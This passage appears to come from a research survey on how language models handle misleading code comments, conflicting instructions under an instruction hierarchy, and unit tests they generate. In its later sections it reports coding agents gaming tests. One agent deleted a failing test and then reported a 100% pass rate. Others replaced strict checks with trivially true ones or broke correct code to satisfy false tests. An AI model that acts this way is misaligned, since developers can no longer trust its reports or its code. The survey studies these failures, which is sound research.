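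The second row isolates trust in text because that copy was never trained on `velmar`. The third row isolates recall because the prompt doesn't mention the rule. If both copies were given the comment and the trained copy gave more cue-consistent answers than the other copy, memory would be strengthening the cue. If both gave the same number, recall would add nothing once a comment had stated the rule.

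The researchers would first need to ask the trained copy for `velmar(4)` without showing any code, to confirm that it had learned the rule. They should also vary the number of training examples. If recall matters, more exposure should make the name harder to override, as it seemed to for facts about popular subjects. The test inputs should be ones for which the code and the rule give different answers, unlike n = 6, where both give 13. A single line of arithmetic is probably too easy to reveal much, so the full experiment would need many invented functions, including some that take several steps to trace.

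A cheaper version could use existing models and names whose words don't describe the behaviour. `fizzbuzz` is the usual name for an exercise that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". Researchers could swap the 3 and the 5 in the code, then compare a model's answers when the function is called `fizzbuzz` with its answers when the function has an invented name. But the code would still look like the familiar exercise, so a model might recall the usual version even without the name.

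## Conflicts between instructions

A prompt can also contain two instructions that no single answer can satisfy, such as "reply in French" and "reply in English". Neither instruction is false, and knowing more about the world wouldn't help a model choose between them. The model needs a rule about whose instruction takes priority. Research on how well models follow such rules is relevant to misleading comments because programmers often word comments like commands, as in "return whether n is odd".

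### Ranking the sources of instructions

A conversation with a chat model is a series of messages, each with a *role*. The application's developer writes the *system message*, which sets general rules, and the user writes the *user messages*. A *tool output* is text that a program returns to the model, such as a web page or the contents of a file. The model receives all of this text as one stream of tokens, with markers that show each message's start and role.

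An *instruction hierarchy* ranks these sources by the priority developers want a model to give them. Wallace and colleagues proposed the usual version in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They generated artificial conflicts and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked source. The training made the model more likely to respect the ranking and better at resisting *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. OpenAI put a similar rule in its 2024 Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It later trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system messages first, developer messages second and user messages third.

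### System messages against user messages

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the ranking in simple cases. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposing constraints, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one constraint in the system message, and the task and the opposite constraint in the user message. They also tested each pair with the constraints swapped, which made 1,200 prompts in total. A program checked which constraint each answer met.

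| Model | Constraint alone | System constraint, user opposed | System constraint, emphasised | Constraints labelled and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 10% | 12% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 43% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% | 75% |

The models could follow most of these constraints when nothing conflicted with them, but they usually ignored the one in the system message when the user asked for the opposite. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped a little. The last column comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Geng and colleagues labelled the constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which one to follow. That raised Llama 3.1 70B from 14% to 80%, while stating the priority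 without labels raised it only to 37%. So most of these models could apply a ranking when the prompt stated it explicitly, but a message's role alone had little effect on which constraint they followed.

Some of the compliance in the table may be a coincidence, because models are also biased towards certain outputs. When both constraints were in the user message and neither had priority, all six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave keywords out rather than include them. A model biased towards lowercase appears to follow any system message that requires lowercase.

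Geng's team then removed the roles and put both constraints in one user message, each attributed to a different source. In one version, a chief executive required one thing and an intern another. In the others, the conflict was between a *Nature* article and a personal blog, or between a majority of experts and a minority. The table shows how often the model followed the higher-status source, excluding answers that met neither constraint.

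| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that claims of authority, expertise or consensus influence models more than message roles do, probably because ordinary training text is full of such claims. The evidence is good for consensus but weaker for the other two. The team presented the conflicting constraints in both orders and assigned each one to each speaker, so a model that ignored status should follow each speaker about 50% of the time. Qwen followed the chief executive only slightly more often than that, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive.

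The system figures are also hard to compare with the others because, in that test, the user's constraint came later and was in the same message as the task. This may have made the model more likely to follow it, regardless of the roles.

### Separating position, role and label

A system message differs from a user message in its position, its role and often its wording, since it tends to read like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these separately while keeping the text of each instruction the same. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the model receives five conflicting instructions on how to write field names, such as `accountId` or `account_id`. They come from a developer's policy, a project's configuration, the user, a tool output and a note the model saved earlier. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to write a file,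 the order of three steps, or whether to refuse an action.

The team tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran each Qwen model with and without written reasoning, for 26 combinations of model and setting, and used a program to score 1.89 million replies. The percentages below cover only *decided* replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

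When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of decided replies. When the same lines were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, to between 23% and 63%.

| Model | First line followed, same message | First line followed, separate messages | Opening policy followed over a later line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B, no reasoning | 85% | 26% | 6% |
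| Qwen 3 14B, reasoning | 72% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, no reasoning | 90% | 57% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, reasoning | 85% | 36% | 37% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% | 53% | 63% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 75% | 53% | 76% |

The last column tests the hierarchy directly, because the policy was in the system message (or the developer message, for gpt-oss) and the competing line came from the user, a tool or a saved note. None of the Qwen models followed the policy in even half of these conflicts. The gpt-oss models usually followed it, as one would expect from their training, though they also differ from Qwen in other ways. They sometimes took no action, and when Laddha and colleagues included those replies, the 120B model followed the policy 51% of the time and the 20B model 35%.

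To test the effect of the role, the team sent the same policy either as a real system message or as a user message with the same label above it. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the policy less often in the real system message in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 points. The policy's position, rather than the system role, may explain this drop. All three families' chat formats also put the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to those descriptions. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which involved no such tools.

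To help separate the effect of message roles from a model's preferences, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured how often eight models followed each of two conflicting instructions when both came through the same channel. They then moved one instruction to the system message. After the move, some models followed that instruction more often, some less often, and some about equally often, so a result from one family of models is a poor guide to another.

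### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

In Laddha's two-way conflicts, no model flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.92% of its decided replies. Laddha's team searched for set phrases, so it may have missed unusual wording. The figure also excludes replies that asked for clarification instead of choosing, since those don't count as decided. Geng's team counted explanations and requests for clarification as well, and found rates from 0.1% for Qwen2.5 7B to 20% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its answers. In those answers, it almost never followed the user's constraint alone, but about half met neither constraint.

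Models that don't mention a conflict may still be able to detect it. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 detailed requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and added constraints that contradicted earlier ones. When they asked models whether a request contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. These are *F1 scores*, which combine the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. The results are good but less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%.

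When the same models received such requests as ordinary work, they were much less likely to mention the conflicts. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any problem 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, usually by asking which constraint to follow.

He et al. then added a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about any they found. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification.

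| Model | Real conflict, normal prompt | Real conflict, told to look | No conflict, told to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The last column is a control that Li and colleagues' study of flawed programming problems lacked. If models raise false alarms about code as often as they do here, some of the extra reports that Li's team got by telling models to check came from models reporting flaws more readily, not from detecting them better.

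He and colleagues also disagree with Laddha's team about order. In three kinds of conflict within a single message, the models they tested were more likely to follow the later constraint. Geng's team found that order made little difference in its tests of status. The studies used mostly different models. The requests in He's study also averaged 139 words and had many constraints, while Laddha's instructions were mostly single lines. Together, the studies show that position can matter a great deal, but they don't support a general rule that the first or the last instruction prevails.

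### Contradictory tasks and forbidden tests

Two studies looked at instruction conflicts in programming. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite exercise descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python problems, to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers checked the rewritten descriptions and corrected the poor ones. One original exercise asked for the volume of a triangular prism. The contradictory version mixed a request for a computed result with a request for a written formula, and the model's function returned both.

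Across the three kinds of flaw, the share of problems that models solved on the first attempt fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Given contradictory descriptions, models mainly wrote programs that ran but had faulty logic. The models were also poor at telling clear descriptions from unclear ones, scoring from −0.1 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification.

Larbi and colleagues graded every program with the exercise's original tests. If a contradictory description specifies two different results, a program that produces the one that differs from the original exercise fails, even though it follows part of the description. Abdelsalam and colleagues' test pass rates have the same limitation.

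In the second study, an instruction conflicts with useful information. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 difficult programming tasks. The models were GPT-5-nano and four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only the task. Others also showed the unit tests that would grade the program, and some of those told the model not to use the tests to write its code.

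On the first attempt, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks without the tests and between 37.2% and 54.7% with all the tests visible. The second range covers prompts with and without the ban, so even the lowest score under the ban was well above the best score without tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models routinely override such prohibitions.

The word "override" may imply more than the scores can show. A test might show that a function should return a list instead of a single number, and a model that has processed this detail may be unable to write its program as if it hadn't. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar problem in Lam and colleagues' experiments, where telling it to ignore false comments barely helped when it answered at once. Using the tests raised the score because their information was correct, whereas using the false comments lowered it.

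### How misleading comments compare

Models usually resolve both kinds of conflict without mentioning it. Without being asked to look for problems, GPT-4o reported only about a quarter of the flaws in Li's programming problems. It pointed out the conflict between instructions in 12% of Geng's prompts and even fewer of He's. These rates aren't directly comparable, but in both areas they rise steeply when someone asks the model to check. A programmer therefore can't infer from a confident answer that the comment and the code agreed.

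The outcome of both kinds of conflict also depends on how the text is presented. Calling an instruction the majority view made models follow it more often, and the reasoning models in Lam's study lost more accuracy to false remarks in comments than to similar remarks in print statements. The effect of a comment's position is less certain, because nobody appears to have repeated Laddha's experiment with the same false comment moved from above a function to below it, or into a separate message. Such a test would be informative because a model processing a comment can draw on the code only if the code comes first.

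A comment differs from an instruction mainly in that it describes the code. "Return whether n is odd" is phrased as a command, but it states what a function does, and that statement is either true or false. Anyone can find out what `compute(4)` returns by running the code. If instructions conflict over whether to reply in French or English, no experiment can settle the question, because the answer depends on who has the right to decide.

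The distinction between an instruction and a claim about the code is less clear in training data and in test writing. HumanEval presents each exercise as an unfinished function that contains only a docstring, so the docstring is the instruction. A model that has learned to write code to match docstrings might carry the habit over to finished functions, where the docstring is only a claim. That could explain some cue-consistent answers, though none of these studies tests it.

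Choosing the expected value for a test is also closer to an instruction conflict, because someone has to decide whether the comment or the code has authority. The instruction hierarchy doesn't settle this, because a function and its comment usually arrive in the same message, often as a file the user pasted or a tool returned, and so have the same rank. Ranking code above comments everywhere wouldn't help either, since generated tests would then accept every bug as intended behaviour.

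### Signs of the choice inside the network

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the source of the pattern that Geng's team had found. He expanded their set of prompts to 120,000, covering conflicts between system and user messages and conflicts involving the three kinds of social status. For each layer, he trained a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would satisfy the higher-priority constraint, the other one or neither.

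The probes improved quickly through the early layers and levelled off near layer 10 of 32. In every setting they reached an *AUC* above 0.89, where guessing normally gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Zeng concludes that the model forms an internal representation of its choice early, and that this signal is strongest when system and user instructions conflict.

The scores probably overstate this. Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUC, so a probe can score well by predicting the most common outcome. If 90% of answers followed the user's constraint and the other two outcomes shared the rest equally, a probe that always gave those percentages would score about 0.93 without using the internal state. Llama 3.1 8B rarely follows the system message, so its outcomes may be this lopsided. The rise over the early layers suggests that the probes did find real information, but this could include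 the type of constraint. For example, a probe that detects a choice between capitals and lowercase can often predict the outcome from which one the model usually produces.

Zeng also used *logit attribution*, which estimates how much each part of the prompt directly raises or lowers the logit of the first token the model writes. For every attention head, he calculated what it copied from the tokens of each constraint and how far that pushed the logit up or down. He then added up the contributions and expressed them as shares:

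```text
share of priority constraint = its contribution
                               / (sum of both contributions)
```

If the priority constraint contributes 3 and the other −1, the shares are 3 / 2 = 1.5 and −1 / 2 = −0.5. Opposite signs mean the two constraints push the token in opposite directions, which Zeng treats as evidence that the model has detected the conflict. He found opposite signs in 26% of prompts where a system message conflicted with a user message, and in 16% of those where a majority conflicted with a minority.

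Zeng then measured how often the priority constraint had the positive share, which he counts as a win. It won 11% of the time for system messages and 72% for majorities. He reports these as percentages of all prompts, but if only 16% of prompts have shares with opposite signs, the priority constraint can't have won in 72% of them. The numbers make sense as percentages of the prompts with opposite signs.

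Contributions of −3 and 1 would give the same shares as 3 and −1, which are 1.5 and −0.5, because dividing by a negative sum reverses the signs. The method would then count the priority constraint as the winner even though it pushed against the token. The first token is also a weak guide to constraints such as a minimum number of sentences, which a model meets or breaks much later.

### Why steering didn't restore the hierarchy

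The model followed majorities more readily than system messages, so Zeng tried to use activation steering to make it follow system messages too. He averaged the internal states at layer 12 for majority prompts, subtracted the average for system-message prompts, and added the difference to the model's state on new system-message prompts. If the difference represented a tendency to follow the favoured source, adding it should have made the model follow the system message.

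Steering changed the answers but did not favour the system message. Zeng asked for the capital of China, with one message allowing fewer than 5 words and the other requiring at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer regardless of which message contained the short limit. In another test, the system message required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user message required fewer than two. With steering, the model used the word 20 times. When Zeng swapped the requirements, putting the limit of fewer than two in the system message, the same steering produced a repetitive, meaningless text with 339 uses.

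Zeng describes this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role. Steering may instead have disrupted the model, since strong steering made the text incoherent and random vectors of the same size sometimes shortened answers too. The summary of *Who is In Charge?* suggests that steering boosted whichever instruction the model already preferred. That doesn't fit the results for the question about China, where the model gave the long answer the user wanted under light steering but a shorter one under stronger steering.

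The way Zeng built the vector may explain the failure. The two groups of prompts differed in format and wording as well as in how often the model obeyed, so the average difference between them mixes all three. Another possible reason is that the directions his probes found for predicting obedience to a system message were almost unrelated to those for predicting obedience to a high-status source, so strengthening one was unlikely to strengthen the other.

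### Similar layers, different measurements

Zeng's probes leveled off near layer 10, and in Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiments on misleading cues, the effect of patching carrier tokens typically peaked at layers 10–11. The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the model settles both kinds of conflict in the same way.

Zeng read only the last token of the prompt, and Abdelsalam's carriers come before it. At the last token, patching had its greatest effect around layers 23–26, far from layer 10. The methods also differ, because a probe, unlike a patch, can't show that the model uses the information it finds. The point where a curve levels off is also a different measure from the point where an effect peaks.

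Zeng's probes for system messages and for social status levelled off at similar layers, yet they relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's internal state. Similar depth is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two conflicts in the same way, and a conflict between a comment and code could also be represented differently.

A proper test would use both kinds of conflict in one model. Researchers could look for attention heads whose removal makes the model follow the system message more often, then remove the same heads while it predicts the output of functions with false comments. If the model then gave more answers that matched what the code does, and its accuracy stayed the same on functions with correct comments, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If only its response to system messages changed, those heads would probably be specific to instructions.

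## Generated tests that disagree with the code

When a model explains a function, it can point out that the comment and the code disagree. When it writes a unit test, it has to write a single expected value instead. That value will usually match either the comment or the code, even if the model never detects the conflict.

### Four possible outcomes

When the comment says "even" and the code ends in `== 1`, a test of `compute(4)` based on the comment fails and one based on the code passes. Which test is better depends on how the conflict arose, so there are four possible outcomes.

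| What went wrong | Test follows the comment | Test follows the code |
|---|---|---|
| The comment is stale | Fails, a false alarm | Passes, correctly |
| The code has a bug | Fails and exposes the bug | Passes and protects the bug |

A failure looks the same in both rows, so it can't show whether the comment or the code is wrong. Of the two bad outcomes, a false alarm is easier to notice because it interrupts a developer, who may investigate and correct the comment. A test that expects the buggy behavior passes until someone fixes the bug, then fails and makes the fix look like the mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) documents that buggy code leads models to write such tests.

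*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real working sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent for more tests of a function that normalises years. The agent wrote a test that expected 1961, but the function returned 1936. The researchers classed the expected value as wrong because it didn't match what the function did. They may be right, but the test would also have failed if it had been correct and the function wrong.

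### What four small models wrote

Abdelsalam and colleagues asked their four models to write three assertions for each of the 45 functions, in each of its three versions. An assertion passed if its expected value matched what the code returned.

| Model | Passing when cue and code agree | Passing with an altered cue | Passing with altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 81.5% | 49.6% | 37.1% |
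| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 50.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% |

The drops ranged from 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, and all eight were statistically significant. (For CodeLlama, the comparison with altered code starts from 81.1%.)

The team labeled assertions for altered code by running each on the altered and original functions. An assertion that passed only on the original was cue-consistent, since the comment still described the original. For altered cues, the team compared each assertion's expected value with a separate definition of what the new cue meant. Across models and types of conflict, 18% to 42% of assertions were cue-consistent, 9% to 23% matched neither the code nor the cue, and up to 15% were non-discriminating.

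The "neither" share is close to the models' ordinary error rate, which was 10% to 22% of assertions when cue and code agreed. The conflict therefore seems to have added mostly errors that matched the cue, rather than errors of all kinds.

Altered cues lowered the models' scores less in test generation than in output prediction, where the drops ranged from 20 to 44 points. This is possibly because a model writing a test chooses its own inputs, and may pick easy ones or ones for which the cue and the code give the same result. Assertions that fit both the cue and the code count as passes, so the pass rates overstate how often a model followed the code when the two disagreed. The selection of functions has the opposite effect, because the team kept only pairs that had misled at least one model in output prediction.

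### Treating the altered code as a bug

These pass rates treat the code as correct. But changing `== 0` to `== 1` under a comment that says "even" is also the kind of fault that testers plant in *mutation testing*. They make small edits to a working program and count how many of the edited versions, called *mutants*, cause at least one test to fail. By that standard, an assertion that matches the name or comment instead of the altered code is a success because it exposes the fault.

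If the altered code is a bug, the model with the lowest pass rate wrote more assertions that expose it than the model with the highest. Mistral had the lowest pass rate on altered code, with about 66% of its assertions failing. No more than 23% of any model's assertions matched neither the code nor the comment, so at least roughly 42% of Mistral's must have matched the comment. Qwen2.5 had the highest pass rate, with 47% failing. At least 9% of its assertions matched neither, so at most about 38% could have matched the comment.

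If the comment is stale instead, all those assertions are false alarms. Without a specification, we can't tell which reading is right, so we can't conclude from the drops for altered code that the tests were bad.

### Tests that cannot reveal the conflict

Here is a function whose comment and code disagree about a single number:

```python
# return whether n is positive
def compute(n):
    return n >= 0
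```

Zero isn't positive, but the code accepts it. Either the programmer should have typed `>`, or the comment should say "zero or more".

| Input | Comment implies | Code returns | Can a test on this input reveal the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True | No |
| −3 | False | False | No |
| 12 | True | True | No |
| 0 | False | True | Yes |

A model might test 5, −3 and 12, which include positive and negative numbers and produce both possible answers. These tests run every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. All three pass, and they would still pass if somebody corrected the code to `n > 0`. Three different whole numbers picked at random from −100 to 100 would include 0 only about 1.5% of the time (3 in 201).

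In the even/odd function, by contrast, every whole number reveals the conflict. The share of non-discriminating tests therefore depends heavily on which functions are tested, and in real projects it may exceed the 15% maximum. Abdelsalam and colleagues note that real conflicts can be subtler than theirs, for example when documentation is out of date only for edge cases.

The way a test checks its result can also hide a difference. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a change to jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, that altered the formatting of its output. One existing test should have changed too, but it kept passing because a helper function removed line breaks before the comparison. None of the coding agents updated the test. The researchers traced the work of one agent, which looked for outdated tests by running them and checking for failures, so it missed this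 one.

Newer models also write weak tests of this kind. *SWE Atlas* (2026) replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0` and ran a test that GPT-5.4 had written. The test still passed, because it checked that the result was 0 when the program had already seen every message, and the working function also returns 0 in that case.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) measured how well agents' tests caught faults in 165 open-source applications, using mutants that each broke one written requirement. Even the strongest agent's tests caught only slightly more than half of the mutants. Letting agents run a correct copy of the program didn't help, which suggests that they could usually work out the right expected values. Their test suites were often too small and lacked the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the faults.

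### Writing tests after a program has changed

If models recall the usual version of a familiar program, they should write tests that fit that version even after the code changes. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took short Java and Python programs from Project CodeNet, a public dataset, and asked each model to write tests for them. They kept a program only if it passed all the tests the model wrote for it.

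The team then altered the programs in 14 ways. Five changed the program's behaviour, for instance by making a loop stop one round early, turning `+` into `-`, or swapping two arguments. The other nine did not change its behaviour, and included empty loops, redundant `else` branches, unused parameters, misleading variable names, and misleading comments in English or Mandarin. The team showed each model only the altered program, in a new session, and told it to write tests that would pass on that code. This instruction makes the code a fairer standard for judging the tests than it was in Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiment.

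| Program | Tests passing | Branches covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% (by selection) | 76.1% |
| Behaviour changed | 66.5% | 60.6% |
| Harmless edit | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Branch coverage is the share of the program's possible decisions, such as both sides of an `if`, that the tests exercise.

One program reads a number n, then n pieces of text, and counts how many are different. A deliberately altered version ignores the last piece. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplied ten different pieces and expected 10, but the altered program returned 9.

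Of 119,163 tests written for programs with changed behaviour, 23,977 failed. Of those failing tests, 23,737 (99%) passed on the original programs while also executing the part that had been changed.

Pass rates after changes in the code's behaviour varied widely between models: 82.9% for GPT-5 Mini, 56.2% for GPT-5.2 and 40.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a smaller open model.

The 78.9% for harmless edits is an average over all nine kinds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of misleading comments. Edits without false text could also worsen results. Adding an unused parameter reduced the average number of tests models wrote per program from 13.2 to 8.1. In the text-counting program, one redundant `else` branch lowered GPT-5.2's pass rate to 80%. Lam and colleagues similarly found that structural clutter hurt output prediction about as much as misleading comments did.

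### Whether the models remembered the original

Haroon and colleagues conclude that models carry over the behaviour of programs they saw in training. The 99% figure supports part of this, because the failing tests described the original program's behaviour. If the models had just made mistakes while tracing the altered code, most of their wrong expected values would have been wrong for the original too.

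The models never saw the original program during the experiment. They may have learned its behaviour in training, but there are other possible explanations. The edits that changed behaviour affected one line on average, so a model may have overlooked them. It may also have inferred the intended behaviour from the rest of the program. When a program asks for a number and then reads pieces of text, the number is normally how many pieces it will read. A model could therefore expect a count of 10 without ever having seen the original, and a human tester might report the altered loop as a bug.

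Repeating the experiment with newly written, unpublished programs would help distinguish between these explanations. If the failing tests still matched the behaviour before the edit, that would show that the models could write such tests without having memorised the programs.

The figures for the two types of edit are also hard to reconcile. A harmless edit leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a test with a wrong expected value would fail on both the original and the edited code. Such mistakes seem common, judging by the fall to 78.9%. Yet after edits that changed behaviour, at most 240 of the 119,163 tests failed on both versions. Either harmless edits confused the models far more than real changes did, or much of the fall came from something other than wrong expected values.

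The pass rates have a related discrepancy. If 23,977 of 119,163 tests failed, about 80% passed, but the reported average is 66.5%. Haroon and colleagues don't explain the gap, which could come from counting test suites that never ran as zero or from averaging over programs instead of tests.

The paper also doesn't report a second set of tests for the unaltered programs. It took 2,155 Python programs to find 100 on which all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests passed. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and a second set might have done worse. Part of the drop after harmless edits could therefore have occurred without any edit.

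Finally, a test that passes on the altered program doesn't prove that the model took the change into account, because it may also pass on the original. Only a test that passes on the altered program and fails on the original would show that.

### Repairing correct code to satisfy a false test

A false test does more harm if an agent changes the code to make the test pass. Suppose a project needs `compute` to detect even numbers, and the code correctly ends in `== 0`, but a stale comment says "odd". An agent writes `assert compute(4) == False` and runs it. The test fails, and because the comment supports the test, the agent changes the `0` to `1`. The test now passes and the code matches the comment, but the function is wrong. The change has also removed the disagreement that might have alerted a developer. The test may have looked like independent support for the comment, although the agent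 had derived it from the comment.

Nobody appears to have measured this sequence with misleading comments, but several studies have examined the effects of incorrect tests in general. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models write a program and ten tests from the same description, run the tests, and revise the program if any failed. On HumanEval, 94.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first programs were correct. One round of revision lowered this to 87.2% when the model used its own tests and raised it to 97.0% when it used correct tests.

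About 89% of Claude's expected values were correct, but only 57% of its sets of ten had no errors. So 43% of the problems had at least one false test, while only 5.5% had a faulty program. At least 38% of the problems therefore had a correct program and at least one false test. Claude's score fell by only about 7 points, so it must have left most of those correct programs working.

A failing test is more likely to be right on harder problems, because the first program is more often wrong. GPT-4o initially solved 46.0% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems. It solved 49.3% after one revision in which the only feedback was that its program had failed.

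Recent agents seem to handle vague, false reports of failure well. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random that correct work had failed verification. In about 98% of cases, the work still passed after the unnecessary repair. But that message contained no expected value, whereas a false test gives the agent a specific wrong result to aim for.

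Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, come closer to that situation. They gave an agent running GPT-5.4 tests from three automatic generators and asked it to fix 100 real bugs. Some of the tests failed even on the developers' correct fix. Of the bugs with such tests (30 to 58, depending on the generator), the agent fixed two or three fewer than when it wrote its own tests. The difference is small enough to be chance, although it went the same way for all three generators.

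Valid tests sometimes misled the agent as well. One bug made Chinese text unreadable on two kinds of page, but the generated test checked only one of them. The agent repaired that page, saw the test pass and stopped.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) can be used to study specific false tests. It changes one expected value in an existing programming task, for example from `assert f(2) == 4` to `assert f(2) == 5`, so that the test contradicts the written specification. An agent can then pass all the tests only by violating the specification.

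Another option is to let the agent change its tests as well as its code. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 455 functions from real projects. When DeepSeek-V3.2 could revise only the code, 79.6% of its functions passed the projects' own tests. When it could also revise its generated tests, 90.8% passed. Revising only the code did slightly worse than writing no tests and just reviewing the code (81.5%), and GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern.

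Letting an agent change tests is also risky. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent replaced a strict check with one that was trivially true. In another case, it deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. If the deleted test had exposed a bug, the agent's report would not have shown it.

Yu and colleagues found that less than 10% of agents' failures came from damaging correct code to satisfy a false test or discarding a valid test to keep faulty code. In most of the other failures, the program passed all the tests the agent had written for it but failed the project's own tests.

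## Generated tests that repeat the code's faults

A faulty program can pass every test an agent writes for it if the agent takes the expected values from the program itself. The agent then relies on the code instead of a correct name or description, which is the reverse of following a stale comment.

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, give a small example. This function should add two numbers, but it also adds 1:

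```python
def find_sum(a, b):
    return a + b + 1
```

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote five assertions for `find_sum`, a function that mistakenly adds an extra 1 to the sum. One required `find_sum(1, 2)` to equal 4 and another required `find_sum(0, 0)` to equal 1, although the name implies 3 and 0. All five passed, but they would fail if somebody removed the extra 1.

### Five prompts for the same exercise

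Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this effect in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. They asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to write tests for 470 short exercises from three public collections. The faulty programs were wrong solutions that the same group of models had written.

| What the prompt contained | Tests that were correct | Faulty programs exposed |
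|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

These figures are averages over the three collections. A test is correct if it passes on a correct solution, and a faulty program counts as exposed if at least one correct test fails on it. The paper reports a 57% gain in accuracy from showing correct code instead of faulty code, which is a relative increase, from 47% to 74%.

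When the prompt contained faulty code, adding a description left the share of correct tests at 47% but raised the share of programs whose faults were exposed from 42% to 63%. The second share can rise without the first because one good test is enough to expose a fault. The description also changed the kind of mistake. On one collection, nearly half of GPT-4's incorrect tests had unsuitable inputs when there was no description, while 98% had a wrong expected value when there was one.

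Huang and colleagues also tested functions from real projects, for which they had no descriptions. Showing models the faulty code instead of the corrected code lowered bug detection from 13.5% to 7.1%, but those figures count only the tasks for which every test was correct. When the team counted individual correct tests, detection fell proportionally less, from 35.3% to 31.0%. The sample was also small and selective, since the team kept only the 41 of 993 tasks for which models had written at least some correct tests.

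### Tests written after the code

In July 2026, another group published a similar comparison with newer models. Each model wrote tests for faulty programs from only the description, only the code, or both. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, which excluded false alarms.

Showing the code beside the description lowered fault detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and showing only the code lowered it by 15.1 points. The study writes these drops as percentages, but they are points. Its summary gives detection rates of 25% for tests written independently and 14% for tests written after faulty code, which is a gap of 11 points or a relative loss of 44%. The results report 11.7% for the same comparison, which is close only to the gap in points. From a starting rate of 25%, a drop of 13.2 points roughly halves detection.

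| Model | Points lost with the code beside the description | Points lost when testing followed coding in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
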